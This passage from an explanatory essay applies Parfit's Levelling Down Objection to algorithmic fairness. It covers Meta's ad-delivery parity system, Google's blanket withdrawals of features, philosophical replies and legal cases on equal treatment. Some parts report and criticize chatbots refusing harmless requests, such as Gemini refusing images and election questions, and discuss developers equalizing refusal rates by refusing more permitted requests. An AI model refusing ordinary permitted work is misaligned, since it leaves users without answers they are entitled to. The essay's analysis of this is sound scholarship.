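Meta may keep the Variance Reduction System (VRS) voluntarily, since it has already extended it beyond what the settlement required. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* announced in October 2023 that the VRS also covered US ads for jobs and credit. But the voluntary version appears to be weaker. When Imana and colleagues labeled their hair product ad as a housing ad, Black people accounted for 43% to 44% of its views. With a job or credit label, they accounted for 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the VRS.

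The legal pressure on Meta may also be easing. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a study of AI and housing searches, notes that the US housing department has proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule. Under that rule, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms some groups more than others. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act itself, so rescinding the rule wouldn't necessarily end them.

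### Features withdrawn from everyone

A company can also end unequal treatment by withdrawing a feature from everybody, much as some US cities closed public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Meta's 2022 settlement, for example, ended the use of the company's Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. The tool let advertisers find users who resembled a group such as their existing customers. Meta had created it by modifying an older tool under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, but an outside audit cited by Imana and colleagues found that the demographic bias persisted.

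Every housing advertiser lost the tool, although no parity formula was involved. People the tool had left out may have gained, because landlords and lenders could no longer limit their ads to people who resembled their current customers. If so, the withdrawal wasn't simply leveling down. The settlement didn't require anyone to measure whether those people saw more ads.

Google Photos is a better-known case. In 2015, the app labeled pictures of two Black friends as gorillas. Google apologized and blocked the label. *Wired* reported in 2018 that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, even in collections full of pictures of those animals, and *The New York Times* found in 2023 that searches for gorillas still didn't work. Google was trying to prevent a grossly offensive error, and there is no sign that it was trying to equalize error rates.

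Google's block on the "gorilla" label equalized the rate of this error across races, because the app could no longer apply the label to anyone. It also could no longer label actual gorillas. The block protected Black users from the insult but removed a minor search function for everyone. That loss was necessary only if Google could not have made the error rare enough by improving the classifier. In 2015, Google may not have known how to do that quickly. This was harder to argue eight years later, though Google could still reply that even one more such error would do more harm than the missing label.

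In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Users had posted historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color, and had complained that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

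During the pause, Gemini refused requests for pictures of people, whatever their race. Any gap in refusal rates between races disappeared, but users who had already been refused a harmless picture were no better off, and many others were now refused too. If equality had been the goal, this would have been a clear case of leveling down. Google's stated goal was to stop producing inaccurate and offensive pictures while it worked on a fix, and the pause achieved that. Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024, about six months later, starting with paying subscribers.

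Chatbots that decline questions about elections are an even weaker example. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, and *TechCrunch* found in March 2025 that Gemini still declined many political questions. Google presented the restriction as a precaution against harmful wrong answers. It wasn't responding to a gap between demographic groups and set no target for one. Users lost answers about candidates and voting but were less likely to get false ones.

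In these three Google cases, a blanket refusal was a quick response to a failure that the company couldn't immediately repair, and it protected people from bad output. The longer such a refusal lasts, the more likely it seems that a better system could have protected them equally well without the loss of function.

### What AI developers disclose

Meta's system is unusual because a court filing states its formula and numerical targets. No comparable public record shows an AI developer tuning a language model's refusals to a demographic target. OpenAI's account of its training method describes scores for safety and helpfulness but not for equality between groups. Anthropic has said its biology filter is broad because of the danger of biological weapons. The idea that developers level down through refusals is therefore an inference from the available tools and the incentives to use them.

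Tools exist for adjusting a closed model's predictions and for choosing among finished models. Meta's case shows that a government can demand a parity target and that a large company can meet it. It also shows how the result can go wrong without anyone intending it, because the settlement's targets measured only the balance of an ad's audience, and Meta could meet them while fewer people saw the ad.

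A developer can equalize refusals between user groups only if it can estimate which group each user belongs to, at least in a test. Meta had profiles, surnames and ZIP codes, but a chatbot's developer may have little information about the person asking. Requests often name the groups they are about, so if developers do tune refusals for parity, they are more likely to do it for those groups than for groups of users.

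## The leveling-down objection in moral philosophy

Almost nobody thinks a society should make its better-off members worse off when no one else gains, but philosophers disagree about whether the resulting equality would be good in any way. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it seems to be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Many people find that absurd, and some of them conclude that equality has no value of its own. Derek Parfit named this argument the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995).

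### Two kinds of egalitarian

Parfit divides egalitarians by their reason for wanting equality. Telic (short for "teleological") egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so they want equality because it makes the outcome better. Deontic egalitarians think people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually justice, and don't believe that inequality makes an outcome worse. On their view, injustice always involves someone doing wrong.

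Telic and deontic egalitarians disagree when nobody is to blame for an inequality. Parfit imagines a world divided by an ocean that no one has crossed. Half its people have a welfare of 100 and half have 200. In another version of this world, everyone has 140. The unequal version has higher average welfare, and its inequality can't cause envy or put anyone in another's power, because neither half knows that the other exists. Telic egalitarians can still say that the equal version is better, but deontic egalitarians can't, since nobody has treated anybody unjustly.

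Parfit also imagines someone who is about to hand out goods in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Telic egalitarians have a reason to redistribute the goods. Deontic egalitarians may think that people who distribute things should do so equally, but that in this case no one has been wronged and nothing needs correcting. As Parfit notes, this view suits conservatives, who don't have to argue against redistribution if there is no argument for it.

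### What the objection claims

Parfit starts with a case of redistribution that he is inclined to accept. Suppose everyone is born a twin, one twin in each pair is always blind, and surgeons can transfer one of the sighted twin's eyes to the blind twin, who then gains sight.

Now suppose transplants are impossible, and the only way to make the twins equal is to blind the sighted one. This would help nobody. But telic egalitarians who regret natural inequality believe the difference between the twins is bad, so they must accept that blinding the sighted twin would make things better in one respect. They must say the same of a natural disaster that leaves the better-off with no more than everyone else.

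Telic egalitarians can agree that blinding people would be terribly wrong, because nearly all of them care about welfare as well as equality. Parfit therefore states the objection more strictly, so that critics must claim the result would have nothing good about it, not even a small benefit that the harm far outweighs.

Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection, but only if they care about more than whether people receive the same treatment. Otherwise, an employer who underpays half the staff could satisfy them by underpaying everyone. Parfit suggests two ways to rule this out. Deontic egalitarians can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse-off, or that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others but no claim to have the others brought down.

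### One choice under several views

Suppose the welfare of Ana and Ben, in that order, can be either (10, 6) or (6, 6). Ben gets 6 either way, so choosing (6, 6) takes 4 from Ana and benefits nobody.

| View | (10, 6) | (6, 6) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality: smallest gap | 4 | 0 | (6, 6) |
| Pluralism: total − k × gap | 16 − 4k | 12 | (6, 6) only if k is above 1 |
| Priority: sum of square roots | 5.61 | 4.90 | (10, 6) |
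| Leximin: worst-off first, then the next | 6, then 10 | 6, then 6 | (10, 6) |
| Sufficiency: number of people with at least 8 | 1 | 0 | (10, 6) |

Strict equality has few defenders, partly because it implies that the welfare distributions (6, 6) and (10, 10) are equally good. Pluralists value total welfare as well as equality, and k is the weight they give to inequality.

Parfit's own alternative is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple way to express this is to score an outcome by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. An extra point of welfare then adds 0.20 to the score if it goes to someone at 6, but 0.15 if it goes to someone at 10. Ana's extra welfare always adds something, so this view never favors leveling down. The view also doesn't depend on comparisons between people, so helping Ben would matter just as much if Ana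 did not exist. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who would have trouble breathing even if nobody lived lower down.

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social inequalities to work to the advantage of the worst-off group, has a leximin version. Parfit found that Rawls gave three different answers to a choice like Ana and Ben's: the equal outcome is better, the two are equally good, and the unequal outcome is better. Parfit thinks the last is Rawls's real view. Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing what position they will have in society, and such people would not give up a possible gain just to limit someone else's.

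Leximin can require large losses for the better-off to secure a small gain for the worst-off. For example, it ranks (6.1, 6.1) above (100, 6). Parfit doubts that anyone could justify such extreme priority without some concern for equality. One justification starts from equal shares and gives the worst-off a veto over departures that would harm them. Leximin would then avoid the leveling-down objection but still depend on the idea that equality matters.

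On a sufficiency view, everyone should have enough. No threshold makes (6, 6) better, though a threshold of 5 makes the two outcomes equally good because both people have enough in each. Larry Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003) responds to a version by Roger Crisp, who bases it on the compassion an impartial spectator would feel for people who are badly off. Crisp rejects both equality and priority, partly because it seems odd to give the rich priority over the very rich.

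### How much weight pluralists can give equality

With two people, the pluralist score can also be written like this:

total − k × gap = (1 − k) × welfare of the better-off + (1 + k) × welfare of the worse-off

If k is above 1, Ana's extra welfare counts against the outcome, and (6, 6) is better overall. Parfit calls people who accept such conclusions Strong Egalitarians. If k is below 1, her welfare always counts in favor, though less than Ben's. People who hold this kind of view, whom Parfit calls Moderates, think (6, 6) is better in one respect but worse overall.

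Critics have called the moderate position trivial, on the grounds that equality is always outweighed. Parfit replies that this is true only when the alternative is worse for nobody. With k at 0.8, the distributions (100, 100), (200, 100) and (200, 70) score 200, 220 and 166. A Moderate would therefore accept the inequality in (200, 100), but would choose equal shares over (200, 70), even though the total would be 200 rather than 270.

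In larger groups, how much weight Moderates can give inequality depends on how they measure it. Parfit mentions a possible problem, raised by Shelly Kagan, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. Suppose that 100 people are at 6 and one of them rises to 10, so that total welfare rises by 4. If inequality is the sum of everyone's distance from the best-off person, it rises by 99 × 4 = 396. To call this change an improvement, a Moderate must set k, the weight on inequality, at about 0.01 or less. Inequality then hardly matters in any case. If 50 people were at 10 and 50 at 6, for example, a k of 0.01 would take only 2 points off a total of 800.

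Measuring each person's distance below the average avoids this. When one person rises to 10, inequality goes up by just under 4, so k can be as high as 1. In the 50–50 case, inequality then takes 100 points off the total instead of 2. Parfit prefers measures of this sort, but not every pluralist can use them. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, the objection lets pluralists give inequality only minimal weight.

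### Must a good outcome be good for someone?

Moderates still accept that leveling down is better in one respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the resistance to this idea to a premise he calls "the Slogan". Parfit calls it the Person-affecting Claim. In the strong form that the objection needs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Blinding the sighted is not better for anyone in any respect.
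2. An outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
3. So blinding the sighted would not make the outcome better in any respect, even though it would produce equality.
4. So equality is not good in itself.

A weaker premise about which outcome is better overall would not be enough, because Moderates already agree that the all-blind world is worse overall.

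Temkin attacks the second step with counterexamples. In one, which he takes from Parfit, a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. Different children would be born under each policy, and those born now would have worse lives than those born later. Using up the resources makes nobody worse off, because the children born now would not otherwise have existed, yet most people think it is the worse policy. Defenders of the premise can answer by limiting it to choices between outcomes with the same people in them, which would still cover the blinding case.

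Temkin's other main example involves the same people in both outcomes. In one afterlife, saints fare well and sinners fare badly, as they deserve. In a second, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. The change from the first to the second is bad for no one, yet many people would say that it is unjust and therefore bad in one respect.

John Broome replies that the injustice of sinners faring better than saints is bad for the saints. Temkin doubts this, since the saints might never learn how the sinners are doing, or might be happy for them. He also imagines a world with only sinners, all living in bliss. If that world is unjust, its injustice is hardly bad for the sinners. Broome denies that it is unjust, because he thinks desert concerns only how people fare compared with others. Temkin answers that people object to an excessive punishment however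 others fare, so desert must also depend partly on how well a person fares in absolute terms.

Someone could defend the premise by counting justice among the things that are good for people, whether or not they notice it. But as Temkin points out, egalitarians could then say that inequality is bad for people in the same way. The premise would be true but no longer count against equality.

Parfit agrees that the premise is weak, but he thinks the example of the saints and sinners is too close to the issue in dispute, because it compares how two groups fare. He asks instead whether it would be good if murderers suffered as they deserve, even when this helps nobody. He thinks not, but only because he doubts that people have the kind of free will needed to deserve suffering. He doesn't think the lack of a beneficiary settles that question, so he doesn't see why it should settle whether equality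 has value.

Temkin thinks that without the premise, the objection is little more than an insistent denial that equality has value, but Parfit thinks it still has great force, though it is not decisive. Parfit's position seems more reasonable, because someone can see nothing good in the all-blind world without having a general theory of value. Temkin's own examples also rely on people's reactions to cases.

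A critic could also replace the premise. In *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, Brett Doran (2001) distinguishes ideals that connect value to individuals in a particular way from those that do not, and argues that this lets critics reject equality while keeping many ideals that don't depend on benefits to anyone. If desert is one of those ideals, Temkin's example of saints and sinners would no longer help egalitarians.

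### Whether priority avoids the problem

Many people turn to the Priority View because of the leveling-down objection. Temkin, following Ingmar Persson, argues that they have less reason to do so than they think. An extra point of welfare benefits a worse-off person exactly as much as it would benefit a better-off person. Prioritarians say the outcome improves more if the worse-off person gets the point, though no one benefits more. So prioritarians, like egalitarians, judge outcomes by something beyond how much people gain or lose. Temkin accepts, however, that prioritarians never have to call a pure loss an improvement.

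In *Giving Up Levelling Down*, Campbell Brown (2003) argues that the objection depends on the phrase "better in a respect", which its supporters have not properly explained, and that on a plausible account of the phrase, prioritarians are as vulnerable to it as egalitarians.

The square-root scores show how this could happen. If Ana and Ben each had 8 of their 16 points of welfare, the outcome would score 5.66. The actual distribution, (10, 6), scores 5.61, so the inequality lowers the score by about 0.05. One could therefore describe the prioritarian score as a value for total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. Leveling down to (6, 6) removes the penalty, which looks like an improvement in one respect.

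Prioritarians can reply that they only add up the value of each person's welfare, and that the inequality penalty appears only when someone else rewrites the sum. But pluralist scores can also be rewritten, as a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's welfare. A critic who treats the two views differently must explain why the inequality term represents a real respect in which one outcome can be worse than another on the pluralist view, but is an artifact of the arithmetic on the prioritarian view. A natural explanation is that telic egalitarians give inequality as their reason and prioritarians do not. The objection then depends on people's reasons for a ranking as well as on the ranking itself.

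### Egalitarians who deny that equality favors leveling down

The replies so far accept that (6, 6) is better in terms of equality, but some egalitarians reject this. *What Is the Difference between (Moderate) Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism?* (2003) challenges the standard definition of egalitarianism, in which a ranking of outcomes by inequality has some weight in the overall judgment, and argues that other definitions are possible.

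Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen defend a principle of equality that ranks outcomes in which everyone is better off above outcomes in which everyone is worse off. A purely structural principle is based only on the pattern of shares, so it ranks (6, 6) and (10, 10) equally, while theirs ranks (10, 10) higher. The idea is attractive because equal shares seem to matter only when what people share is worth having.

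That preference alone doesn't settle the choice between (10, 6) and (6, 6), because Ben has 6 in both. The principle must also favor outcomes that are better for some people and worse for nobody. Critics may then suspect that it combines equality with a concern for welfare and calls the result equality. Pluralists would reach similar verdicts while keeping the two values separate. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to anyone who thinks a single ideal of equality explains both concerns.

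### Goods whose value depends on what others have

Ana's loss did nothing for Ben in the example, but with some goods it would help him. Harry Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, summarizes a paper he wrote with Adam Swift on goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. Legal representation is one of their examples. If Ana can afford ten hours of a lawyer's time and Ben, her opponent in a lawsuit, can afford six, limiting Ana to six hours gives Ben no more legal help but improves his chance of winning.

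Brighouse and Swift argue that leveling down positional goods can make some people better off in other ways, and perhaps overall. It can also make a competition fairer. Prioritarians and supporters of sufficiency can therefore favor it without believing equality is good in itself. Devon Cass calls this the convergence thesis in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (2023) and extends it to wealth with an example from Adam Smith. Smith observed that a laborer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. When the rich raise the standard for a respectable appearance, poorer people can lose self-respect and social acceptance even though they own as much as before.

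This doesn't refute Parfit's objection, which concerns losses that help nobody. In the lawsuit, Ana and Ben level down in lawyers' hours, but Ben gains the chance of winning that Ana loses. Since they both want to win, the change is a transfer in terms of what matters to them.

Leveling down a positional good does not always help either. In *What is a positional good?*, Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing anyone's rank leaves the same three people with the jobs. Reducing everyone to the lowest level forces employers to choose in some other way, but there are still only three jobs. Tyssedal concludes that the worse-off gain at most a possibility of doing better, which is too little to count as a benefit.

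That conclusion is too strong if the new method is fair. In a lottery, each of the seven people who previously had no chance of an attractive job would have a 30% chance. But that gain would come from the lottery, which employers could hold without reducing anyone's education, so by the usual test the loss of education would still be leveling down. The lawsuit is different because Ben's chances depend on the size of Ana's advantage, not only on who ranks higher.

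Education also has value apart from competition, so a policy that reduces it may leave even the least educated worse off overall. Brighouse and Swift acknowledge this possibility. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* argues that this possibility weakens the case for leveling down, because unequal education may help create more and better jobs. Cass adds that governments could make education less positional, for example by requiring employers to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need.

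### Equal standing

Neither solution works for goods that consist in rank, such as first place in a race, which only one person can have however many good jobs there are. Cass argues that a person's status as a citizen is a good of this kind, and that it is the main concern of relational egalitarians. Philosophers in this group, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care about whether people stand as equals, not about equal shares for their own sake. They would need to know more about Ana and Ben than (10, 6). Removing Ana's advantage could free Ben if it lets her dominate him, but relational egalitarians may not object to the inequality if the two never meet.

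They can therefore reject blinding the sighted without conceding that it would be good in any respect. They can also explain why abolishing hereditary titles might help commoners who gain no property, since nobody would outrank them any longer.

Standing can also be leveled down. Suppose that only landowners can vote, and a new ruler abolishes elections. Landowners and other subjects are now equal in this respect, although nobody has gained a vote and the ruler stands above them all. Relational egalitarians who think equal standing is good in itself face a version of Parfit's objection. They could answer that the landless have gained something, because they are no longer inferior to their neighbors. But Parfit classifies people who value equality because it improves relationships or self-respect as valuing its effects, not equality in itself.

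## Whether the objection applies to error rates, and when leveling down can be justified

Parfit's objection concerns welfare, or how well people's lives go. An error rate doesn't measure welfare, so a defender of parity rules could say the objection doesn't apply. But this difference can also count against the rules, because philosophers who defend equality despite the objection usually want people's lives to go equally well, which gives them no obvious reason to want equality in every statistic about a group.

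### Errors that hurt people and help nobody

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that none of the leading parity rules explains what is wrong with an unfair algorithm, because each can require pointless harm. His examples involve a hospital program that distinguishes malignant tumors from benign ones. Malignant tumors are fatal without treatment, and the treatment has severe side effects, so either kind of misdiagnosis harms the patient.

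Suppose the program is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the 95%. The hospital could still equalize accuracy by making the program worse for the majority, which would add 40 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 majority patients. Thomsen thinks there is no moral reason to do this, not even a weak one outweighed by the harm.

Another rule requires the same balance between false alarms and missed tumors in both groups. Suppose most of the program's mistakes about majority patients are false alarms, most of its mistakes about minority patients are misses, and untreated tumors kill only majority patients. The hospital could equalize the balance by replacing some of the majority's false alarms with misses. More people would die, and no minority patient would get a better diagnosis. (Thomsen's case against demographic parity works like the perfect filter,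 with tumors that are malignant more often in one group.)

Some egalitarians answer Parfit by accepting that leveling down is better in one respect. Thomsen argues that this answer doesn't justify parity rules, for two reasons. Egalitarians compare whole lives, and a group's error rate may have little to do with how its members' lives go. Parity rules are also symmetrical, so they allow a developer to close a gap by making either group worse off, even the disadvantaged one.

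Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refused hostile requests about transgender people far more often than those about Canadians. A developer could equalize the rates by relaxing the safety system for requests about transgender people. If transgender people's lives are worse on the whole, this change would make lives less equal, so an egalitarian would have a reason to oppose it.

Leveling down can extend to people's conduct. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that a classifier will judge them. In one example, the designer can simultaneously give two groups equal error rates, equal precision and equal stakes, but only by reducing compliance in the advantaged group. For a filter, the equivalent would be to equalize base rates by getting the better-behaved group to send more harmful requests.

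Thomsen's hospital example makes the objection look especially strong because a wrong diagnosis can kill. A wrongful refusal may only take up a user's time while they rephrase a question, or it may leave someone without advice they urgently need. Thomsen thinks an algorithm's unequal treatment of groups is bad when it causes harm, and that the same mistake harms some people more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar argument by Long, who thinks decision makers should set different thresholds when errors harm one group more. If a wrongful refusal harms users in group B twice as much as users in group A, over-refusal rates of 5% for both groups harm B more. Equal harm would require 5% for A and 2.5% for B.

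### Parity as a duty

The philosopher Sune Holm offers a defense of parity rules against the leveling-down objection. He reads them as a form of deontic egalitarianism, which is about justice rather than better outcomes. On this reading, defenders of parity can say that the developer wrongs group B by serving it worse, without claiming that over-refusal rates of 10% for both groups are a better outcome than 5% for group A and 10% for group B.

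This avoids Parfit's objection in its original form, but not Thomsen's version, which concerns reasons for acting. If the developer can't improve the filter for group B, a duty of equal treatment still gives the developer a reason to refuse more harmless requests from group A. It's hard to see how those extra refusals would make up for a wrong to B.

A defender of parity could adopt Parfit's suggestion that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse-off, but would then have to give up the parity rule. Under that rule, error rates of 10% for both groups are acceptable, while 5% for group A and 10% for group B are not. Under a duty based on Parfit's suggestion, the unequal rates are acceptable if the developer can do no more for B, and 10% for both is objectionable if A's extra refusals were pointless or B's rate could have been lower.

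Holm has also tried to base parity on a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that Broome's principle requires equal chances for individuals, which equal rates for groups don't guarantee. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests from each group. Everyone in group A faces a 10% risk. In group B, the fifth of users who write in dialect face a 50% risk, and the others face none.

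### Whether people should share errors equally

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) give the most direct defense of equal errors in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*. They separate how much of something a person should get from how likely a system is to make a mistake in working that out. People may need or deserve different amounts of help, but Kuppler and colleagues see no reason why anyone should need or deserve a higher risk of error, so they conclude that everyone should face the same risk.

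They mention the leveling-down objection as a problem for equal shares of resources, but they don't consider it for errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize them for ignoring the harm that people suffer when a system gets worse for their group. The argument also has a gap, because even if nobody deserves a higher risk of error, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to raise the risk for people who now face a lower one.

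The general case for equality that Kuppler and colleagues start from, however, counts against leveling down. It holds that a distribution is legitimate if everyone has good reason to accept it and nobody has good reason to reject it. Users in group A have good reason to reject extra refusals that help nobody. Users in group B have good reason to demand a better filter, but not a worse one for A.

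Their proposal also goes further than the usual parity rules, because they want the risk of error to be the same whatever a person's characteristics, including the one the system is trying to predict. For a filter, this means someone with a harmful request must be as likely to get the wrong decision as someone with a harmless one. A filter that wrongly refuses 10% of harmless biology questions would have to let through 10% of requests for help with a biological weapon, unless the developer could reduce the rate of wrongful refusals.

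That result seems wrong because the two errors affect people differently. In Thomsen's hospital, every mistake is bad for the patient. He contrasts this with a parole system, in which a high-risk label is bad for the prisoner whether or not it is correct, and a mistaken low-risk label is good for the prisoner. Refusals are more like parole, because a user with a harmful request benefits when the system mistakenly answers it, and other people are harmed. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that users are treated fairly.

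Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give parity rules a more limited role. They argue that theories of justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, while group fairness rules are used to detect whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups. For harmless requests, the ideal might be that everyone gets an answer. Each wrongful refusal would then be a departure from the ideal, and a gap in wrongful refusal rates between groups would be a sign of bias.

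In one of their examples, a teacher gives a B to everyone in one group and a C to everyone in the other, though all the students deserve a B. Comparing the groups' averages reveals the bias. If the teacher responds by giving everyone a C, the gap disappears, but all the students now have lower grades than they deserve. A developer therefore needs to check both how far the system's outputs are from what they should be and which groups its mistakes affect.

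Hertweck and colleagues also ask whether the check on groups has to be egalitarian. They acknowledge that a rule of equal departures can lead to leveling down and consider requiring a minimum standard for each group instead, but they don't choose between the two. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter that one group gets 100% and another 90%, as long as 90% is enough, should prefer the minimum, while someone who thinks the remaining gap is itself a sign of injustice should keep comparing the groups.

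Other philosophers also treat a gap as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of the two kinds of error as initial evidence of unequal care. Hellman considers such a difference only suggestive, because the ratio also depends on base rates. For example, the filter that satisfied equalized odds in the earlier example had the same error rates for both groups, but it made about 20 wrongful refusals for each missed harmful request in group A and about 4 in group B.

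If a gap in error rates matters as evidence that a developer has neglected group B, refusing more of group A's requests removes the evidence without correcting the neglect.

### A duty to disadvantaged groups

Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), propose that a model is unjust if it could perform better for systematically disadvantaged groups without performing disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. This rule doesn't require equality between the groups. They argue that developers tend to treat advantaged people as the normal case and build models that work best for them. Giving priority to disadvantaged groups helps to remedy past injustice and avoids prolonging it.

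In the example with human reviewers, moving reviewers from group A to group B led to 18 more wrongful refusals for A and 27 fewer for B. If B is disadvantaged, A's loss is probably proportionate, and the rule supports the change. Refusing another 45 harmless requests from A does nothing for B, so the rule does not support it.

However, the rule allows leveling down for advantaged groups. If B's results are already as good as the developer can make them, the model satisfies the rule whether A's over-refusal rate is 5% or 10%. The rule does prohibit leveling down for disadvantaged groups. Relaxing a system that protects transgender people well would violate it, because the developer could restore their protection without making any advantaged group worse off.

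Lazar and Stone consider unequal performance worse when it is avoidable, when it results from past injustice and when the organization responsible is powerful. A filter that refuses harmless requests because annotators misread a dialect would meet all three conditions if a large company ran it. A gap that comes from an innocent statistical effect is less serious. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that neither this theory nor its main rivals can fully explain why some algorithms seem morally worse than others. It compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and harm demographic groups unequally, yet seem morally different.

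### Four reasons against leveling down and two possible justifications

Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting leveling down in machine learning:

- It harms the better-served group unnecessarily when good performance is valuable in itself, as in cancer screening.
- It shows unequal concern for the people affected, and can weaken solidarity and stigmatize them.
- It wastes a chance to reduce long-standing inequalities, which is the purpose of equality law and of fairness research.
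- It conflicts with most theories of justice, including those that combine equality with other values.

The last of these adds little to the first, since most of those theories reject leveling down because it harms people for no benefit. The second and third are more distinctive because they apply even to someone who cares mainly about equality. A developer who closes the measured gap may feel no further pressure to help the worse-served group.

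Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that strict egalitarians could accept leveling down, and that a law could require it. They also discuss two ways it might bring a later benefit, one of which is by removing an entrenched advantage. US colleges, for example, have often spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges could not afford to spend that much on every team, so reaching a fair level may require spending less on the men's teams. This argument works because the money is limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it is usually a bad argument when applied to rights such as voting, or to goods such as accurate cancer screening, that one person can have without taking them from another.

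The other justification is temporary pressure for reform. In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Deborah Brake, a legal scholar whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on, defends this decision because the county acted in support of the couples' claim, gay and lesbian residents understood it that way, and the suspension was meant to end with everyone able to marry.

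### Whether equal treatment is enough in law

Legal disputes are a good test of the idea that equality requires only equal treatment, because governments have often responded to discrimination claims by taking a benefit away from everyone. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. The Court reasoned that the city had no duty to run pools and that closing them denied access to Black and white residents alike.

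Access to the pools was now equal, so a parity formula would give Jackson a perfect score, but few people would say that the city had treated its Black residents as equals. They had asked to swim in the pools, and the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than let them in. Brake argues that discrimination does social as well as material harm, and that leveling down can make the social harm worse.

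The Supreme Court has sometimes found formal equality insufficient. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), it rejected the argument that a prison policy of separating inmates by race was neutral because all races were segregated equally.

In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Supreme Court explained why US law accepts leveling down as a remedy. Robert Mathews challenged a rule that exempted many women, but not men in his position, from a cut in Social Security benefits. Congress had specified that nobody would get the exemption if it was unlawful, so Mathews could not have gained any money by winning. The Court held that he could sue anyway, because unequal treatment can stigmatize people and a court can end it by withdrawing a benefit as well as by extending it. The Court then upheld the exemption, so women kept the benefit, although Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the case as one in which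 women lost it.

Brake doubts that withdrawing a benefit removes the stigma. In *Cazares v. Barber*, another case that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, a student won a lawsuit after her school excluded her from an honor society over her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. The school district canceled the ceremony and withdrew from the program. Her classmates lost the honor because of her claim and she still didn't receive it, which could well have lowered her standing at school.

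The British case *A v. Home Secretary* (2004) is not a clear-cut example of leveling down. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial but didn't apply to British suspects, who could pose the same threat. In 2005, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality. This gave foreign suspects some freedom but made British suspects subject to new restrictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues mistakenly say that the government responded to the ruling by extending indefinite detention to British citizens.

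The case still shows the weakness of a complaint based only on equal treatment, since detaining British suspects too would have answered it. To object to detaining all suspects, a person has to appeal to the right to liberty, which doesn't depend on how the government treats anyone else. Similarly, users in both groups can object to a filter that refuses half of all harmless requests, even though it treats the groups equally.

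Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast US law with EU law, which puts more weight on people's real opportunities and makes leveling down harder to justify. But EU law doesn't prohibit it altogether. Austria used to give members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that other workers had a right to the same benefit until Austria changed its law. US law would not necessarily have given them this interim benefit. The ruling still allowed Austria to level down, and it then abolished the holiday for everyone.

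### Why most justifications fail for refusals

Refusing one person's harmless request frees only a little computing capacity for anyone else, so the argument about entrenched advantage rarely applies. Users in A may have an unfair advantage if the developer tested the filter mainly on people like them, but the remedy is to test it on users in B as well.

Leveling down is easier to justify as temporary pressure, though only within narrow limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that researchers or developers could deliberately lower a model's performance for an advantaged group so that a company can't profitably release it until it works for everyone. This could work if the advantaged group includes most of the company's customers. But the Benton County suspension put pressure on the state because people knew about it and understood its purpose. Users who get an unexplained refusal learn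 nothing about group B and are more likely to blame the chatbot.

A developer who controls the filter also doesn't need to release a deliberately worsened version to put pressure on itself, because delaying the release creates the same incentive. The argument is even weaker for harmful requests. If a developer let through more hateful texts about one group to draw attention to poor protection for another, the people in those texts would be harmed for the sake of a campaign they hadn't chosen.

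### Scarce reviewers and competitive advantages

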